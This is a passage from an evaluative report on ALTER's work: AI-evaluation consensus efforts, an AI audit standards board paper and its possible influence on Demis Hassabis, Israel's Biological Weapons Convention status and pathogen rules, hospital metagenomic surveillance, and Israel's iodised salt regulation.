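Manheim has also spent much of his time on Evals-Consensus.AI, a loose coalition trying to establish what specialists agree on about testing AI models. Irving Torres manages the coalition and Andrea Loehr leads a systematic literature review, while Manheim has helped mainly with methods, contacts and fundraising. The project used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. This can show where experts still disagree as well as where they come to agree.

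The survey was complete by mid-2026, but its organisers were still writing up the results. A workshop had accepted the review, and its findings also went into a paper on "evaluation cards", a common format for reporting test results.

In their paper on audit standards boards, Manheim and colleagues argue that even good standards would soon be out of date. They point out that ChatGPT used several underlying models and gained image generation in less than a year. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if someone releases a biological design tool that it can use. They want a permanent, independent board to keep revising the standards for AI audits, much as the US Financial Accounting Standards Board issues guidance when new accounting questions arise.

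The board's auditors would examine the finished model, its training data, interim versions, monitoring after release, and whether staff can raise safety concerns and stop a project. They would also report every serious problem they found, including those the company had already fixed. Otherwise, Manheim and colleagues argue, the company can use the audit to debug its model, and the public never learns that the company had built something unsafe.

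The paper is inconsistent about how much power the board should have. One section says audits should reveal facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers, but a later one calls for standards groups to set tests that models must pass, with development or release halted if they fail. The paper also leaves the board's structure, funding and governance to a future coalition of companies, auditors and governments. This is a serious gap because the paper's main objection to existing schemes is that companies control them, and a board that needs the same companies' support could end up with the same problem. The paper concedes that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the body meant to police it.

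The first version of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful". The published version says more cautiously that current approaches can be. In mid-2025 Manheim was still inviting suggestions for an organisation to host the board, and none of the later updates reports that he found one.

### Did the paper influence Demis Hassabis?

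In the mid-2026 update, Manheim gave a different sign of success. He wrote that language models had estimated a 40% probability that a recent proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "substantively informed, directly or indirectly" by the audit-board paper.

Hassabis made the proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay from 14 July 2026. He called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body to have a mostly independent board and to start work before the end of the year.

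| | Audit-board paper | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Set and update standards for auditors | Design tests and run them on models |
| What it examines | Companies' processes and safety culture, as well as models | Mainly the dangerous capabilities of frontier models |
| Power over releases | Unclear | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market |
| Funding | Left open | Mostly from industry |
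| Reach | International, not tied to one government | Led by the US, with shared international standards as a later aim |
| Main precedents | Accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines | FINRA |

Both schemes have a permanent body that updates its standards, draws on industry and includes independent members. These are general features of the regulators that both took as models. The paper never mentions FINRA, and Hassabis cites no source for his idea. His proposal also depends heavily on the industry, which is what the paper warns about most. Critics raised this immediately, and Fortune (2026) quoted Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that "self-regulation is not viable".

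Hassabis could have found the shared ideas in many other places. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation to see how AI audits might work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) pointed to the independent board behind international financial auditing standards three months before ALTER's preprint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposed an institution to accredit and discipline AI auditors, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the US. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also backed new bodies based on older regulators, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

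Manheim doesn't say which language models he asked, how he worded the question or how much the answers varied. The models could compare the two texts and guess how ideas spread, but they had no record of what Hassabis or his staff had read. The question was also very broad, since "indirectly" would include an adviser who had read someone else's summary of the paper. Even if accepted, an estimate of 40% means that influence was less likely than not, yet Manheim presents it as an example of ALTER's "likely impact".

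Asking the same models about the other three works would be a useful check. If each also scored about 40%, the figure would mostly reflect how common the idea had become, rather than anything specific to ALTER's paper. Much better evidence would be an acknowledgement from Hassabis or his staff, or an unusual feature found only in ALTER's paper and Hassabis's proposal. Without either, it is more likely that Hassabis borrowed directly from financial regulation and would have made much the same proposal if ALTER's paper had never appeared.

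## Biosecurity and public-health policy in Israel

Much of ALTER's work on disease depends on Israeli officials having time for it, unlike its AI work, which is mostly international. Officials had very little time after the war began in October 2023. In its end-2023 update, ALTER described its projects on infectious disease, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and iodised salt as being at a "near-complete standstill". Since then, only the salt project has come close to changing Israeli policy.

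### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. According to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 189 states have joined. Egypt, Syria, Haiti and Somalia have signed the convention without ratifying it. Only Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it.

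Israel joined the Geneva Protocol in 1969, according to AMP EID's *Israel*, a database page on disease-related treaties. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage, a gap the later BWC was meant to close.

ALTER's updates mention obstacles to Israel's joining the Biological Weapons Convention without naming them. Disclosure is a more likely obstacle than cost, since UNODA puts Israel's share of the treaty's expenses at only about $12,000. The treaty's members have agreed to report every year on their high-security laboratories, their biodefence programmes and any past research on offensive weapons. Israel has long preferred ambiguity about its unconventional weapons, and it has little reason to join while Egypt and Syria have not.

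Manheim began by looking for people who might help change this. By mid-2023 he had worked with the foreign ministry, Israeli academics and several delegations to the treaty's meetings. He and Rona Tobolsky, ALTER's policy fellow, also attended the treaty's Ninth Review Conference in 2022.

The war put this on hold. In his mid-2024 update, David Manheim conceded that Israel's situation was much less favourable to engagement with the BWC, but thought this made significant change "more plausible, rather than less, in the coming few years". He didn't explain why. A war can unsettle a fifty-year-old policy, but it can also make a government less willing to give up any military option or trust an international body.

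In December 2024 Manheim went to the annual meeting of the treaty's members in Geneva. Delegates suspended the meeting for most of the day while they looked for someone to chair it, and it failed because they found no one. According to ALTER's end-2024 update, Manheim used the time to discuss with delegates what was keeping Israel from joining the treaty and how it might eventually join.

UNODA's 2026 guide still lists Israel among the four states that have neither signed nor joined, and the three ALTER updates since that meeting report no further work on accession. Manheim's forecast was for "the coming few years", so it could still come true, but nothing so far supports it.

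### A hospital network to detect new pathogens

A standard laboratory test checks for one pathogen or a short list of them, so a doctor has to suspect the right one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can pick up an organism nobody was looking for. In 2022, Israeli researchers used it to trace an outbreak of eye infections around the Sea of Galilee to a rare, hard-to-diagnose parasite, and then designed a standard test for it. They already knew there was an outbreak, whereas a surveillance network would sequence samples routinely, before anyone had noticed anything unusual.

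In *Threat Net* (2023), Sharma, Pannu and colleagues proposed doing this in hospital emergency departments. A hospital would take samples from patients with symptoms, and a laboratory would sequence them, discard the patient's own genetic material and compare the rest with known organisms. A sequence that matched no known organism, or matched one not expected in the sample, would prompt an investigation.

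How early such a network detects an outbreak depends heavily on the share of patients it covers. If one infected person in ten goes to an emergency department, the network covers half of all such visits, and sequencing finds the pathogen in 80% of infected patients, each infection has a 4% chance of being detected (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8). The chance of at least one detection among n infections is then 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 74 infections. If the network covers only a tenth of visits, reaching 95% takes 373 infections.

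These made-up figures leave out delay. People take time to fall ill and go to hospital, and the laboratory takes time to produce a result. If these delays total 12 days and the outbreak doubles every four, 74 infections will have become about 600 by the time anyone knows. Even so, 600 infections are much easier to contain than the thousands there would be if doctors noticed the outbreak only when wards began to fill.

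Manheim was interested in policy on metagenomic monitoring before ALTER was well established. He co-wrote *Managing the Transition to Widespread Metagenomic Monitoring* (Liang, Wagstaff et al., 2022). In 2023 ALTER mapped how Israeli institutions were already using sequencing. It then worked with Isabel Meusel on a paper, co-written by Sharma, that applied the Threat Net approach to Israel and analysed what it would cost.

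In its end-2023 update, ALTER expected the paper to be ready for submission within the month. Meusel was due to present it at a conference in Australia in June 2024. The journal *Health Security* accepted it about a year later, and it had been published by mid-2026. The updates don't give the estimated cost or the size of outbreak the network would miss. The government would have to fund the network every year, at a cost that depended mainly on how many patients the hospitals sequenced. Nearly all of those patients would have ordinary illnesses, so the network would seldom find anything new.

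In its mid-2026 update, ALTER argues that Israel would make a useful pilot for other countries because it is small and has advanced healthcare and expertise in computational genomics. Size is probably the best of these reasons, because a few large hospitals in a small country can cover a good share of emergency visits, the most important factor in the calculation above. A ministry or a group of hospitals would still need to pay for a pilot, and Manheim does not report any offers.

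Manheim has also looked for support abroad. By mid-2025 ALTER had joined the International Pathogen Surveillance Network, which a World Health Organization (WHO) centre runs to promote pathogen sequencing. It had also decided to concentrate its biosecurity work on implementing monitoring, protective equipment, and screening by companies that make DNA to order. In ALTER's mid-2025 update, Manheim explained that other organisations were turning the past decade's concepts into engineering projects, a change he strongly supported.

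### AI and Israel's rules on dangerous pathogens

Manheim's contract with RAND, which also brought ALTER income, led to a report on how AI might affect future pathogen design. RAND published it in the second half of 2025, and he presented the work on 10 December at a side event during that year's BWC meeting. He said the purpose was to make the risk concrete enough for policymakers to act on. The updates include no example of a government changing policy because of the report, although it would be early to expect one.

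Manheim has since taken part in preliminary international talks on safety standards for cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely. The talks have not yet led to a project. In Israel, he focused more specifically on the rules for research on dangerous pathogens.

The Knesset passed a law in 2008 to regulate that research. The law set up a council to oversee laboratories and made the health minister responsible for issuing detailed regulations. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of Preventing the Leakage of Biological Pathogens and Knowledge* (2025), an audit of how the law has worked, found that 16 years later ministers had updated the list of pathogens but had issued no regulations on implementing the law or supervising the laboratories. Of the 43 institutions authorised to hold pathogens, 22 had not set up the internal committee that approves such work.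 A Knesset subcommittee withheld part of the audit for security reasons.

The auditors also found that the Health Ministry had done nothing to regulate synthetic biology (the design of new biological systems or the redesign of existing ones). The council had already told the ministry that the field needed attention. The auditors cited as examples the controls that the European Union, the United States and Australia have on buying hazardous DNA sequences. They warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce, and recommended that the council consider AI tools when it decides how to handle the publication of sensitive research.

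ALTER began talking to Israeli biosafety specialists in the first half of 2025, and by the end of the year it was starting work with the oversight council on possible changes to the rules. Manheim also spoke about the misuse of AI at the council's annual seminar, and wrote that useful conversations about new rules followed. By mid-2026 much of this work was on hold because of the war, and he called the way forward uncertain.

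The comptroller's staff did their audit between August and November 2024, before ALTER reported any of this work, so the case for reform does not depend on ALTER's advocacy. ALTER could contribute expertise on AI, which the council may lack. But the ministry has long left its existing law without regulations, and it could do the same with an amended one. Writing the overdue regulations might reduce risk more than adding AI to the law, and would also help with the BWC, which requires its members to enforce the ban at home.

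### How short of iodine Israelis are

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that control growth and brain development. Most countries add iodine to salt so that people get enough. Israel has never required this, partly because experts assumed that people who live near the Mediterranean and eat a lot of dairy could not be deficient.

Israel's first national iodine survey, in 2016, tested urine from 1,023 schoolchildren and 1,074 pregnant women. The Hebrew University's *Israeli Children at risk from Iodine deficiency* reports low intakes in 62% of the children and 85% of the women. The medians are more reliable than these percentages, because a single urine sample is a poor measure of one person's usual intake. The median was 83 micrograms per litre for children, against a WHO minimum of 100, and 61 for pregnant women, against a minimum of 150.

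A smaller study of 166 children in 2020 and 2021 found a median of 80.1, which was no improvement. *Results of the national biomonitoring program show persistent iodine deficiency in Israel* (Barnett-Itzhaki, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion. Desalination is one likely cause, because it removes iodine and about 70% of the population drinks desalinated water. *המחסור ביוד באוכלוסייה בישראל ועידוד השימוש במלח מועשר ביוד* (Sadeh and Davidovitch, 2025), a policy paper from the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, adds that only about 5% of Israelis use iodised salt, compared with 88% of people worldwide.

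### Does the deficiency cost four IQ points?

In its mid-2023 update, ALTER estimated the expected loss for the median Israeli newborn at four IQ points, but it did not show a calculation or cite a study. Four points is more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a very large effect for a whole population.

The direction of the effect is well supported. Tal Spiro's 2025 Knesset research brief, *העשרת מלח ביוד*, states that even mild deficiency can reduce children's intellectual ability and that severe deficiency can cause serious disability. The size of the effect in Israel is much less certain, because the best-established harm comes from severe deficiency and Israel's is mild to moderate. *Moderate Iodine Deficiency Is Common in Pregnancy*, an Israeli study, found that moderate deficiency did not alter thyroid test results in mothers or their newborns. Since iodine affects the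 brain mainly through thyroid hormones, this result is evidence against a large loss of intellectual ability. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because the study did not measure intelligence and standard blood tests could miss a brief shortage early in pregnancy.

Some loss is likely, as ALTER claims, because Israel's median of 61 micrograms per litre is near the bottom of the American Thyroid Association's range for mild to moderate deficiency in pregnancy, which runs from 50 to 150. But ALTER's figure of four points is more a high guess than a finding, at least until it publishes its reasoning. The case for iodised salt doesn't depend on that figure, because adding iodine costs so little that even half a point per child would be an excellent return.

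### The salt campaign

Experts had called for action on iodine long before ALTER took up the issue. In *משיבים את היוד לציבור*, a presentation from the Health Ministry's nutrition division, Endevelt notes that nobody carried out a committee's 1996 recommendation on iodine. Two more ministry committees and a government committee on prices later called for regulation, and the researchers who conducted the national survey called for legislation. Manheim, Tobolsky and several other people and groups started their campaign around the end of 2022.

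By mid-2023 the effort to iodize salt had stalled. The salt manufacturer seemed supportive, but the Health Ministry had not made iodine a priority, and Manheim doubted that the government then in office would allow progress. In 2024, after the war had begun, ALTER hired its lobbyist, and on 23 December two members of the Knesset, Nissim Vaturi and Eli Dallal, introduced a bill.

ALTER's end-2024 update announces the bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק פיקוח על מחירי מצרכים ושירותים* (2024), as part of ALTER's project "to have Israel iodize table salt". The bill would have barred shops from charging more for iodised salt than for ordinary salt, whose price the government controls, but it would not have required anyone to add iodine. According to its explanatory notes, iodised salt cost about 8.90 shekels a kilogram and ordinary salt about 1.80. A cap would have removed the main reason not to buy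 iodised salt, but one company had about 85% of the market, and the bill did not oblige that company to keep making iodised salt once it could no longer charge a premium.

A separate proposal for a Health Ministry regulation that would make iodine in salt compulsory has advanced instead. By July 2025, the health and industry ministries had both signalled support for universal iodisation, and Manheim was due to speak at a Knesset meeting on 16 July. On 14 July, Sadeh and Davidovitch sent their paper to the chair of the Knesset's health committee. They wrote that regulations requiring iodine in salt were already awaiting the health minister's signature, and they recommended the price cap only as a fallback.

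At the end of the year, ALTER wrote that "we have gotten" the ministry to commit to the regulation. This takes too much credit, because the ministry's nutrition staff had been working on the problem for years, and doctors' associations, university researchers and the Taub Center were pressing for the same thing. ALTER may well have helped to make a neglected issue a higher priority, since it paid for a lobbyist and kept raising the subject in the Knesset. Outsiders can't tell how much time it saved.

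The regulation was still in review in mid-2026, and Manheim wrote of a "nominal success" and "glacial" progress. In September the Health Ministry announced its plan. Ynet's *Israel to require iodized table salt as widespread deficiency raises health concerns* reports that binding rules should follow within about two years. Until then, manufacturers don't have to iodize their salt.

### What the regulation would change

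The Jerusalem Post reported that the rule would require 30 milligrams of iodine in each kilogram of ordinary table salt sold to households. The ministry expects this to add about 45 micrograms to a person's daily intake, or 30% of what an adult needs. It plans to monitor the population and adjust the dose. It also plans to regulate packaging, because iodine escapes from damp or badly stored salt. The ministry doesn't expect the controlled price of salt to rise.

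The dose looks too small for pregnant women, the group with the biggest shortfall. An adult produces roughly 1.5 litres of urine a day, so an extra 45 micrograms would raise the concentration by at most 30 micrograms per litre. The median for pregnant women would rise from 61 to about 90, still far below their minimum of 150. Children are much closer to their minimum and could reach it.

The main reason is that the regulation exempts the food industry. Only about 15% of the salt Israelis eat is added at home, and the food industry supplies most of the rest. WHO recommends iodising both household salt and the salt used in processed food. According to Tal Spiro's brief, 11 countries in WHO's European region require this by law. Extending the rule to bread or other processed food would probably help pregnant women more than raising the iodine level in table salt, and the benefit would not depend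 on how much salt people add to their food.

### Why an existential-risk group works on salt

Iodine deficiency is not an existential risk, so donors who support ALTER out of concern about AI or pandemics could reasonably object to the project. Manheim acknowledges that it is outside ALTER's highest priorities, but says the work is valuable in itself and gives ALTER access to lawmakers it would not otherwise meet.

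The first part of his reply is convincing. The campaign cost little, and if it brings an effective rule forward by even a year, an extra year's newborns will benefit. The second part is harder to assess, because Manheim has not named an AI or biosecurity policy that advanced because of someone he met through salt, and he expected little from Israeli AI regulation. Contacts at the Health Ministry could be more useful than contacts in the Knesset, since the ministry is also responsible for the pathogen law. But the ministry contacts have not yet been enough to keep talks on that law going during the war.
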